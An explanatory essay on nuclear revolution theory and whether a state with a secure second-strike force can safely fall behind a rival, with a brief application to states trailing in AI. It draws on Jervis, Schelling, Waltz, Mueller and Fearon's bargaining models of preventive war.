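# The nuclear revolution argument that secure second-strike forces make falling behind tolerable

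## Second-strike forces and what it means to fall behind

The theory of the nuclear revolution in international relations holds that once two nuclear-armed rivals can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither can win a war, and most of the old reasons for competing over armies, allies, territory and economic growth lose their force. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in the 1980s. If the theory is right, a state can fall behind a faster-growing rival in conventional arms, wealth or technology and remain tolerably safe, provided its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Several historians and political scientists reject that conclusion. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on four of their books, they share the puzzle of why nuclear-armed states, particularly the United States, have kept competing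 as if the theory were false.

### First and second strikes

A first strike is a nuclear attack by the side that shoots first, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever it has left. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb its enemy's best first strike and still do damage the enemy would find unacceptable. Two rivals who both have this ability are in nuclear stalemate, also called mutual assured destruction.

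Strategists also distinguish attacks by their targets. Counterforce attacks are aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Their targets include missiles, bombers and submarines, as well as nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. An attack on cities leaves the victim able to fire back, so an attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to attempt counterforce. An attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is called a disarming strike, or a "splendid first strike". Damage limitation is the lesser aim of reducing the harm the attacker suffers, by destroying enough of the enemy's weapons on the ground and intercepting enough of the rest. Few leaders would consider losing five cities a victory, even if they would otherwise have lost fifty.

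### Viner and Brodie on retaliation

The idea that atomic weapons might prevent war is almost as old as the weapons. In September 1945, six weeks after Hiroshima, the University of Chicago hosted forty-six scientists, economists, sociologists and officials to discuss controlling atomic energy. The historian Theodore Draper, in a 1983 lecture printed in The New York Review of Books, traced the first use of the word "deterrent" for the bomb to a memorandum the economist Jacob Viner wrote for the meeting. Deterrence means discouraging an attack through fear of what would follow. Only the United States had the bomb then, but Viner expected the monopoly to end and reasoned that retaliation in equal terms would then be unavoidable. He called the bomb "a war deterrent, a peace-making force".

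Viner's former student Bernard Brodie, a naval historian, also spoke at Chicago and published the classic version of the argument the next year. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had said, only if they had no retaliation to fear. An aggressor that faced retaliation would suffer far more destruction than Germany just had, even if it won, and no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. Under those conditions it would make "relatively little difference" which side had more bombs. Brodie thought the chief purpose of the armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

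All of this depended on the threat of retaliation. Brodie argued that a bomb would encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of substantial retaliation. He therefore made guaranteeing the ability to retaliate in kind the first priority of American security policy.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

By the late 1950s many people assumed that this condition would be met automatically. Albert Wohlstetter counted Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan among them in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He argued that they had confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike second. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles would still be mad to attack an America with ten obsolete bombers and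 ten hydrogen bombs, which assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points under extremely strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving the attack directed at it was about one in a million.

He argues that a retaliatory force must do six things: operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. Each kind of force can do some of these more easily than others.

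Missiles in silos, which are underground launch tubes, sit in fixed places that an enemy can find. To protect them, engineers harden each silo so that only a very close explosion will wreck it, and build the silos far enough apart that one warhead cannot destroy two. The owner can also launch the missiles before the enemy's warheads land. This is frightening because there is no dependable way to call a missile back. Wohlstetter expected leaders to wait for unambiguous evidence before giving such an order.

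Submarines survive by hiding. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why they are hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so a hunter must rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. A single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses one gains very little. Their weak point is communication. Wohlstetter noticed early on that an enemy could jam long-distance signals to the submarines that were to carry Polaris, a new American ballistic missile, or destroy the transmitting centres.

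Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, known as road-mobile launchers. Crews keep the trucks moving and hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Winter-Levy says they are absent from American roads because the public would not tolerate them.

Bombers on the ground are easy targets, so they need enough warning to take off before an attack arrives. A commander can partly offset this weakness by sending them towards their targets early and recalling them if the alarm proves false. Keeping them in the air all the time is expensive. Wohlstetter found that many Americans believed a third of the bomber force was airborne and ready at any moment, but the official figure of 31 flying hours a month per bomber implied about 4 per cent, some of them without bombs.

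Most large nuclear powers mix these methods so that no single discovery exposes all their weapons, although Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker can prevent retaliation without destroying every weapon. Lalwani listed two other ways to do so: disabling command and control so that the order to retaliate never arrives, and building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launches.

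### Counting survivors

The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to its deterrent value. Suppose one state has 300 warheads in exposed positions, and its rival could expect to destroy all but 5 per cent of them, leaving 15. A second state has only 100 warheads but keeps 60 of them on submarines that nobody can find, so 60 survive and the smaller arsenal poses four times the threat. If the first state doubled its arsenal to 600 without better protection, only 30 would survive. Some surviving warheads would still fail to reach their targets. If orders reach 90 per cent of them, 80 per cent of those work, and 90 per cent of those get past the defences, about 65 per cent of the survivors arrive. That is roughly 10 warheads from the first state's original 300 and 39 from the second state's 100.

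The average number of surviving warheads can also mislead, because it hides the chance that none survive. If the 300 warheads are on fifteen submarines, twenty to a boat, and each boat has an independent 5 per cent chance of escape, the expected number of survivors is again fifteen, but the chance of losing every boat is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. With the same odds for 300 single-warhead missiles in separate silos, the chance of losing all of them is about one in five million. An attacker would therefore have a nearly even chance of destroying the whole submarine force, but would face at least twenty surviving warheads if it failed. Assuming independence is generous to the defender, since one breakthrough in tracking could expose the whole fleet at once.

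The size of a force still matters, because an attacker needs more missiles to destroy a larger one. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined a defender who needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an enemy whose own missiles each have an even chance of destroying their target. Each extra missile that the attacker aims at every target halves the number that survive.

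| Missiles the defender owns | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Fired per missile owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 1/2 | just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | just over 3/4 | more than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | just over 7/8 | more than 2,400 | 3 |

The number of missiles an attacker needs thus grows faster than the defender's arsenal. Schelling concluded that a disarmament agreement holding both sides to low numbers could make a surprise attack easier. But a larger arsenal gives less protection as the enemy's accuracy improves. If each missile's chance of destroying its target rises from 50 to 90 per cent, an attacker can reduce 800 targets to 80 by firing one missile at each, about a third as many as it needed before.

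The figure of 100 was Schelling's illustration, and nobody has established how much damage is "unacceptable". Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, another RAND study, asked whether deterrence was easy and used ten million Russian dead as an example of "small damage". Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered. He also thought a government might accept terrible risks if it believed the alternative was a disastrous defeat or an attack on itself. The threshold therefore depends on the attacker and on what it stands to lose by waiting.

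Vulnerable forces create a further danger when both sides have them. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether rational players could reason their way into war. Each side may have only a slight wish to attack, but each knows that the other might strike out of fear, which gives it more reason to go first. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, going first gains them little, and each has less reason to fear that the other will. This is why strategists who followed Schelling saw an enemy's safe submarines as partly reassuring.

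### Relative gains

A relative gain is measured against a rival's gain, and an absolute gain against one's own starting point. If two neighbours with economies of equal size trade with each other, and one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 5, both become richer. But after twenty-five years the second economy is about twice as large as the first, and if both governments spend the same share of income on their armed forces, the second can buy about twice as much.

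Falling behind is a serious matter for a state without nuclear weapons. No authority above states will reliably punish an aggressor, and a neighbour that is friendly today may have different leaders when it is twice as strong. The slower-growing state may reasonably turn down a profitable trade agreement because its neighbour would profit more. It may also arm, look for allies, or consider a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

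*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt, which helps explain why a secure second strike might change this calculation. Brute force takes or holds something directly, and its success depends on the opponent's strength. The power to hurt works by making an opponent afraid, and the opponent's own power to hurt does not cancel it. An army that was adequate against an equal may lose to a neighbour that has doubled in size, but sixty warheads that are sure to arrive will do much the same damage to that neighbour's cities however large its army has become. However, Schelling cautions that the willingness to hurt, and the credibility of a threat to do so, still depend on how much the adversary can hurt in return.

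### Conquest, coercion and lost influence

Falling behind here means losing ground in conventional military, economic or technological power while keeping a nuclear arsenal. A state in that position might suffer any of three losses, and the second-strike argument may hold for one but not another.

Conquest is the seizure of a state's territory or the overthrow of its government by force. The argument is strongest here because a threat to retaliate is most believable when the victim has nothing left to save. Schelling thought it "virtually out of the question" that the United States could conquer Russia and use its economy, except by threatening disaster and inducing compliance.

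That exception is coercion, in which the stronger state leaves its rival's territory alone but demands concessions. The demands that matter most concern core interests, such as territorial integrity and the survival of the regime. Coercion can be deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from acting, or compellence, which aims to make it change what it is already doing. Under stalemate, the outcome is supposed to depend on the balance of resolve, or which side cares more about the stakes and will run more risk for them. Winter-Levy offered Russia as an example. By his rough figure, the American economy is fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage on any issue over which Moscow would risk nuclear escalation. Nuclear forces therefore protect the weaker state only on issues where it would take that risk, and a rival can press it on matters that fall just short of that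 point.

The remaining losses are losses of influence: allies drift away, terms of trade worsen, and the state has less say in the rules that other countries follow. No state can plausibly threaten nuclear war over a technical standard or a lost export market. Proponents of the theory answer that allies and distant territory matter less to a state that is safe at home. They accept that the loss may occur and dispute only how much it matters.

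An AI lead, meaning an advantage over a rival in the capability and use of advanced AI, could widen gaps in wealth and military power faster than ordinary growth does. Applying the nuclear revolution argument to AI raises two questions. The first is whether a secure second strike would protect a state that trails in AI, and from which losses. The second is whether that state would trust its arsenal enough to act as if it were safe.

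## The case that nuclear stalemate makes relative gains less dangerous

A state that arms only to protect itself may frighten its neighbours into arming too, and all of them can end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis observed that without an authority above them, even governments content with the status quo find it hard to reach goals they share. He argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear stalemate removes much of the danger. He reasoned that neither side can win an all-out nuclear war, so a government cannot turn stronger forces into victory. Growth, allies and territory therefore add less to its safety, and it can accept bargains from which a rival gains more.

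### Why neither side can win

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis claimed that no country would win an all-out nuclear war, even if winning only means being better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war. Britain and France won the Second World War by this test, because Nazi domination would have been worse than the war. Jervis chose it over a stricter test, which requires a state to end a war better off than it began, because most of the Allies would fail that one, except the United States and perhaps the Soviet Union.

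His test compares what a state would lose by fighting with what it would lose by giving way, and leaves out the enemy's losses. American officials often did count them. Harold Brown, as Secretary of the Air Force, told the Senate in 1968 that the Soviets might not be deterred if they expected to recover several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 called for forces that would leave the country in noticeably better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. Jervis called this way of thinking "remarkably apolitical" because it ignored what the war was about. Suppose a state loses forty cities in a war over a border province and its rival loses a hundred and twenty. The state has done better than its rival but would have been far better off giving up the province.

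Jervis argued that no one could win a nuclear war because of its scale, mutuality and speed. Few political aims could justify destruction on the scale he expected. He estimated that the worldwide effects would be about ten times those of any earlier war and doubted whether societies or economies would ever recover, though he did not claim that humanity would die out.

Mutuality means that both sides suffer the destruction, along with countries that took no part. Without it, even a very destructive war can have a winner. The Second World War destroyed the regimes that began it but left the United States stronger. Jervis thought Soviet leaders might reasonably consider their terrible losses worth bearing for the power and prestige they had gained.

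A conventional war must last a long time to do enormous damage, which gives either government the chance to stop it by offering concessions when its losses become intolerable. Nuclear forces could do that damage in days or even hours. Neither side could be sure of having time to bargain between attacks, even if leaders hoped to fight slowly.

War remains possible under nuclear stalemate. Like Wohlstetter, Jervis allowed that a government may rationally fight if it expects peace to be even worse, and he added that accident or irrationality can also cause war. A declining state that expected peace to end in its destruction could rationally fight, so the argument works only if decline itself is bearable.

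### Why superior forces lose their value

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that the closer an attacker comes to winning something important, the more surely it invites retaliation. It can safely pursue only small gains, which are hardly worth a war. Like Brodie, he thought that having more warheads than the enemy changes little, because a leader who has to ask whether the country would lose two cities or ten will look for a way to avoid the risk altogether.

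Leaders have more room to gamble in a conventional war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping to seize the resources it needed for its war in China and then hold a defensive line until the Americans tired of fighting. Waltz thought the plan depended on a series of possible but unlikely events. He argued that leaders take such chances when defeat seems distant and the damage it would do seems limited. With nuclear weapons, they are more careful because they are uncertain whether their country would survive.

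Waltz also argued that a technological lead should matter less because missiles do not fight other missiles. An old missile that can survive an attack and reach its target deters as well as a new one. Battleships did have to fight one another, so the British *Dreadnought* made older ones obsolete in 1906 because its guns had greater range and power. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. He also noted that missiles still have to survive an enemy's missiles, but he thought this a much simpler problem.

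Jervis argued that a stronger state cannot count on using its army locally while keeping nuclear weapons out of the fight, because a local fight can grow into an all-out war that neither side wanted. Schelling called this kind of risk "the threat that leaves something to chance." During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and Kennedy remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Because leaders cannot rule out such mistakes, they cannot confidently use a local advantage where a nuclear-armed defender's interests are deeply involved.

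West Berlin is a good example. It lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and Soviet-bloc forces around it far outnumbered anything the West could send. According to Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on Jervis's book thirty years later, both Eisenhower and Kennedy recognised that a determined attack would take the city, and only the threat of nuclear war made its defence plausible. In July 1961 Schelling advised Kennedy to plan any nuclear strike in a war over Berlin mainly to signal risk to Moscow, and only secondarily for the target's military value. The Soviet Union never took the city. However, Gavin also argues that there would probably have been no Berlin crisis without nuclear weapons, because the United States would have been unlikely to guarantee such an exposed city.

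### Territory, allies and growth

If an enemy cannot profit from conquest, a state has less need of the assets that once protected it, most clearly territory. An army defending by conventional means wants room to retreat, but a government that relies on retaliation does not. Waltz concluded that such a government no longer has to fight for land to make itself safer. He contrasted this with Germany before 1914. Without a secure second-strike force, which could have deterred both France and Russia, Germany planned to attack France first because it saw no other way to avoid fighting them at the same time.

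Allies also add less to a state's safety. Waltz argued that two weak states can combine their armies but not their nuclear forces, because using nuclear weapons may be suicidal and no government will leave that decision to another. He agreed with the French president Charles de Gaulle that nuclear weapons had made alliances obsolete, but only at the strategic level. Britain and France had their own nuclear arsenals but still depended on the United States because they were weak in conventional arms and economically vulnerable.

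Economic growth matters less for safety because a deterrent costs a rich state relatively little. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who has defended and revised the theory, explains why in Gavin's roundtable. A retaliating state needs to destroy only tens to a few hundred targets to bring down a modern society. Each side in the Cold War had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, so an attacker would have had to destroy almost all of the other side's warheads to prevent such retaliation. But Waltz himself attributed the rank of the great powers to their immense resources as well as their nuclear weapons, so a state whose economy falls behind may lose rank even if it remains safe.

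### Accepting unequal bargains

Suppose a trade agreement would add $20 billion a year to one state's income and $60 billion to its rival's, and each would spend 5 per cent of the gain on its armed forces. The rival's military spending would then rise by $2 billion a year more than the first state's, or $40 billion more over twenty years. Without nuclear weapons, the first state might be wise to give up its $20 billion a year to prevent that. Under nuclear stalemate, the rival could not conquer the first state even with a larger army, so refusing the agreement would make the first state poorer without making it safer.

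But this reasoning doesn't cover gains that could end the stalemate. The weaker state can ignore a rival that spends its extra money from an agreement on tanks, but not one that spends it on finding submarines, jamming launch orders or intercepting missiles. The weaker state would then have to spend part of its own gain on protecting its forces, and should refuse the agreement if the gain would not cover the cost.

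### What revolution theorists predict

In his 1989 book, which several contributors to Gavin's roundtable quote, Jervis wrote that if nuclear weapons have the influence he attributed to them, the superpowers should stay at peace, crises should be rare, and neither side should push its bargaining advantages to the limit. The status quo should also be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes should have little to do with the nuclear or the conventional balance. For a state that is falling behind, the argument implies the following.

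| Area | Without secure second strikes | Under nuclear stalemate |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races | A state must match its rival's gains or risk defeat | A modest, well-protected force is enough, and superiority buys little |
| Alliances | Losing an ally can decide a war | Losing an ally does little to endanger the homeland |
| Preventive attack | A declining state may gain by fighting early | Fighting early is as ruinous as fighting late |
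| Crises | The stronger side can push for large concessions | Both sides are cautious and look for compromise |
| Economic rivalry | A rival's faster growth may lead to defeat later | A rival's faster growth affects wealth and influence more than survival |

Nuclear stalemate should discourage preventive attack only after the rising state has secured its forces. Waltz recognised that a nuclear power might be tempted to destroy a hostile country's first few weapons. Formal bargaining models give more exact conditions under which a coming shift in power makes it worth fighting now.

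The Cold War record on crises seemed to support the theory. Jervis wrote in 1988 that the superpowers had gone more than a quarter of a century without a severe crisis, unless one counted the 1973 Middle East war. He added that new evidence made the Cuban crisis look more like a compromise than an American victory. The record on arms fit the theory much less well. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who studies the non-use of nuclear weapons, points out in Gavin's roundtable that if leaders had believed the theory, they would have built small retaliatory arsenals and modest conventional forces. The United States instead pursued counterforce, missile defences and the ability to fight limited nuclear wars.

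### Why the defender should prevail

Stalemate restrains both sides, so a Soviet leader could have reasoned that the Americans would not risk destruction over Europe either, and demanded changes there. Jervis answered in Gavin's roundtable that compellence is harder than deterrence, for reasons that do not depend on the size of either side's forces. The defender usually values what it has more than the challenger values gaining it, and the challenger must take the first step that creates the danger. Even a small demand also makes the defender wonder where the demands will stop, which gives it more reason to resist. Waltz likewise presumed that a state protecting its own territory is more determined than one trying to annex it.

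This matters a great deal to a state that is falling behind, because its will to keep its own territory need not shrink with its share of world output. The advantage is less certain when both sides believe they are defending something. Jervis noted that states that wanted only to preserve the status quo have gone to war because they had incompatible ideas of what their security required. He also noted that nuclear weapons did not deter Syria, which had none, from attacking Israel in 1973. Syria nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights, and Israel had no reason to be confident that the Syrians would stop there.

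### Primacy and the rise of Japan

After the Cold War, Jervis applied similar doubts to the pursuit of economic and political leadership. In *International Primacy* (*International Security*, 1993), he asked whether the United States needed to strive to remain the leading state. He defined primacy as being much more powerful than any other state on the usual crude measures, such as national output and the size of the armed forces. A state with primacy can influence more issues and more countries than any rival. He wrote that the question would not have been worth asking in earlier centuries, because the great powers always struggled for position. He doubted that the struggle was still worthwhile, at a time when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them.

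The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1993) replied in the same issue with *Why International Primacy Matters*. He wrote that the answer seemed so obvious that he at first wondered why Jervis had asked. He conceded that people might have forgotten why primacy was centrally important, and set out to restate the reasons. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1995) described wealth and technological supremacy as the basis of a state's geopolitical weight, and urged the United States to increase its own relative economic power while reducing Japan's.

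Others thought that primacy could not last whatever Washington did. The National Interest's *Less is More* called American predominance a passing aberration, because states grow at different rates and new powers keep emerging. Waltz's *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) named Japan, China and either Germany or a West European state as candidates to become great powers, although he expected the United States to lead for some years. If decline is unavoidable, a government must decide how much to sacrifice to delay it.

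A supporter of primacy can accept everything Jervis wrote about nuclear war and still disagree with him about primacy. If the great powers can no longer settle disputes by fighting, economic strength may matter more to the outcome, and a state whose economy falls behind would then lose more influence than before. Influence is the main benefit of primacy under Jervis's definition, so the dispute is largely about how much that loss matters.

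The exchange is the closest precedent for asking whether a nuclear-armed state should tolerate technological decline, though an imperfect one. Japan was an American ally without nuclear weapons, and few Americans feared that it would conquer them or threaten their cities. Its economy stagnated in the 1990s, so the United States never had to live with being overtaken. Still, neither their own nuclear arsenal nor Japan's friendliness stopped Americans from worrying about relative gains.

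### Where Waltz, Glaser and Van Evera differ

Waltz extended the argument further than Jervis, to almost any country that acquires nuclear weapons. He expected new nuclear states to become as cautious as the superpowers, even if they were bitter enemies sharing a border. Jervis disagreed, arguing that a strongly dissatisfied government may challenge the status quo even when its military prospects are bleak, because people who find a situation intolerable tend to persuade themselves that they can change it. Waltz also gave part of the credit for the long peace to bipolarity, the division of power between two states far stronger than any others. Under bipolarity, each of the two knows who its enemy is and can judge its strength fairly well. With three or more great powers, the second-strike argument would have to hold without that advantage.

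Glaser has defended the theory but narrowed it. In Gavin's roundtable he limits it to pairs of states already in stalemate, which excludes the United States and North Korea, for example. He also thinks conventional forces may be worth more under stalemate than Jervis allowed, and he asks how long stalemate is likely to last. Jervis had written that a shield able to protect society from nuclear attack was "impossible in this century if not forever". Glaser replies that the difference between a couple of decades and forever matters, because governments that expect defences to work in twenty years have a reason to start competing now.

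Glaser does not conclude that all governments must seek a disarming strike. A government could compete hard to keep its own retaliatory force safe while leaving its rival's alone. It might prefer this if it would remain highly vulnerable anyway, since being somewhat less vulnerable than the enemy would bring little bargaining advantage. Glaser expects Jervis's predictions about peace, crises and bargaining to hold while stalemate lasts, even if its future is in doubt, but he thinks those about arms races may not.

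Stephen Van Evera reached similar conclusions from a broader theory of war. He argued that governments fight more readily when they believe conquest is easy, as many European leaders did in 1914, and that secure second-strike forces make it almost impossible to conquer a great power. Jervis put more weight on the shared risk of losing control, which restrains leaders even in limited conflicts. Van Evera attributed much of the remaining danger to leaders who wrongly believe conquest is still easy.

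### What Jervis conceded

If stalemate makes superiority pointless, it is hard to explain why American leaders pursued it for decades. Jervis admitted in Gavin's roundtable that there was "significant tension" in his work between describing how states behave and prescribing how they should. He had needed to prescribe only because officials were rejecting his advice. He discussed the problem only briefly in the book because he wanted to persuade people to stop seeking superiority and thought dwelling on its popularity would make this harder.

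Declassified documents later convinced him that American leaders had hoped to escape mutual vulnerability even more than he had realised. He came to think that people in office felt a duty, which academics did not have, to prepare for the least terrible outcome if war came. He also accepted that he had wrongly assumed the Soviet Union could easily keep its forces secure. But he still argued that when leaders took positions, bargained or tried to stay out of crises, they thought about the absolute losses a war would bring, not about who would lose less.

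This concession separates the claim that a state can safely let a rival pull ahead from the claim that its leaders will do so. The first may be true even if the second is false. Evidence that governments kept competing counts heavily against the theory as a prediction of their conduct, but it counts against the theory as advice only if they had good reasons to compete.

Jervis also denied that stalemate makes limited war safe. He accepted part of the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear stalemate makes smaller conflicts safer to start. For example, Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their common border, though on a very small scale. But the extreme form of the paradox requires the chance of escalation to be zero. Glaser explains in Gavin's roundtable that this is never realistic, because a state could always launch a limited nuclear attack on purpose or fire some of its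 weapons by accident.

American policy depended on the remaining danger of nuclear war. The United States had promised to defend its European allies, and it believed that Soviet-bloc armies were stronger than theirs. If nuclear war had been truly impossible, the promise would have been worth little and the allies would have been exposed. Jervis wrote that the possibility of an inadvertent war was therefore "not a bug, but a necessary feature". But too much danger could start a war nobody wanted.

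James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense in the 1970s, challenged this argument by asking why new American weapons should upset the balance if it is so robust that large differences in forces do not matter. Jervis thought the weapons could encourage an arms race and a false belief that leaders can control a nuclear war once it starts. He acknowledged that his book had not given the question full attention.

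### Mueller's objection

The political scientist John Mueller agreed that the superpowers had been peaceful and cautious but denied that nuclear weapons were the reason. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the memory of the Second World War, which killed some 50 million people, was frightening enough to deter another. He added that the United States and the Soviet Union were largely content with what they had won in 1945, that Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over major war, and that both governments believed a small conflict could escalate into a ruinous one with or without nuclear weapons. He compared nuclear war and major conventional war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and from the fifth. The first is more terrifying, but nobody who finds life even minimally satisfying is likely to do either.

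Mueller argued that American industry was the great deterrent. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the Americans from mobilising again and wearing it down over several years. Nuclear superiority had not prevented the Korean War. Stalin at least allowed that war to begin in 1950, when the Americans had far more atomic weapons than he did. Mueller added that if nuclear strategy had shaped the Cold War alliances, the United States would have been a lukewarm member of NATO, since most of its allies contributed little to nuclear defence and could drag it into a war.

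Jervis replied to Mueller that the destruction from conventional war is not like that from nuclear war. Most people in Germany, Italy and Japan survived the Second World War and many later prospered, while nobody knows whether a society could rebuild after a nuclear war. The countries that Mueller described as destroyed were also the losers. In a conventional war at least one side can hope to profit, perhaps quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Many American officials had believed for years that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe at low cost. Had that happened, the United States might have made peace rather than fight its way back onto the continent.

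Jervis and Mueller agreed on a good deal. Jervis accepted that the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power and that modern states have less to gain from war than their predecessors did. Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons might be useful insurance against another Hitler, or against a government that feared it was about to lose an arms race catastrophically. He also admitted that nobody can rerun the postwar decades without the bomb. The long peace is weak evidence for the nuclear revolution argument because both men's explanations predict it.

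A secure arsenal still deters a rival that has grown, but a declining state loses the industrial strength that Mueller credited with deterring Stalin. If Mueller was right, such a state would have to depend much more on its rival being content with the world as it is.

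## A bargaining model of when a shift in power leads to war

War destroys things that two states could have divided between them. If both governments agree on who would probably win, they should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one. The first is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and may gain by hiding or exaggerating them. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain would suit both sides but one of them will have good reason to break it later.

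### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

A rising state might promise its rival never to use its future strength to demand more. If the promise held, both states would prefer it to a destructive war. But no authority above them can enforce it, and once the rising state is stronger, its rival will have to accept harsher terms because it would probably lose a war over them. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

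A shift in power can lead to war even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken about the other. Fearon also points out that the declining state need not expect an attack; it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. The prospect of coercion and lost influence can therefore give a state a reason to attack preventively even if it is safe from conquest.

In 1914, for example, the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans without attacking Germany or Austria, and their leaders feared that this would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks the fear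 made them more willing to risk war.

### How large the shift must be

In Fearon's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war grows from p₁ to p₂, and war inflicts a fixed loss c on the declining state. A number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so a very patient state would fight over almost any decline. This is because war in the model is a single loss, which the winner can recover over an endless future. The formula applies only when the rising state's later demand is smaller than the whole prize. Nuclear war fits these conditions badly, since the damage might be permanent and a state might give up the whole prize to avoid it.

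Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats war as destroying a fraction d of everything in dispute, now and in the future. To prevent an attack, the rising state can offer the declining state everything today and promise concessions later. But the declining state won't believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could then get by fighting. If today's offer and the believable promises are together worth less to the declining state than what it expects from war now, it attacks. A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising state has more time to make concessions before it becomes strong enough to withdraw them.

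Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls once, by Δ, and both states are very patient. War then follows if Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. The fall must exceed about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and about 33 points if it would destroy a quarter. If war would destroy half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

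These thresholds favor peace because, in this version of the model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If the rising state makes the offers, it can take those savings, and the declining state may have reason to fight over a smaller decline.

### Relative gains when force is cheap

Whether states can cooperate also depends on how much fighting would harm them. Scholars disagreed about whether governments care mainly about absolute or relative gains, and usually traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it instead to the constraints states face. When fighting would do little harm to the state that starts it, even a state that wants only absolute gains has to worry about its rival's gains, because a relative loss now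 can lead to an absolute loss in a later war. When fighting would do too much harm for force to be worth using, that worry disappears, and the same two states can accept unequal bargains like the trade agreement described earlier.

The number of states matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two. But if a state has several rivals and turns down a profitable agreement with one of them, it falls behind the others.

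### A worked illustration

In this example with illustrative numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods and value both periods equally. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. A war in the first period settles the division for both periods and costs the declining state c. If there is no war, the rising state makes a final offer in the second period, and the declining state either accepts it or fights.

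If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 of the prize in each of the two periods, minus the cost of war, or 1.6 − c. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second, the rising state will offer it only what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 − c, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + max(0, 0.3 − c).

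If losses from war are small, with c = 0.1, fighting yields 1.5 and waiting at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks. Both states would do better if they could bind themselves to give the declining state 0.8 of the prize in each period. It would then get 1.6, and the rising state would get 0.4, compared with the 0.3 it could expect from a war that also reduced its payoff by 0.1. But in the second period the declining state would settle for 0.2, so the rising state has no reason to leave it 0.8. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, waiting could yield 1.6 and the states could avoid war.

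If war is ruinous, with c = 5, fighting yields −3.4 and waiting yields at most 1, so the declining state waits. With these odds, it attacks only if c is below 0.6. In its simplest form, the nuclear revolution argument is that once c exceeds 1, no decline is steep enough to justify an attack, because even a state certain to win today and certain to lose tomorrow would get only 2 − c from fighting, which is then less than 1.

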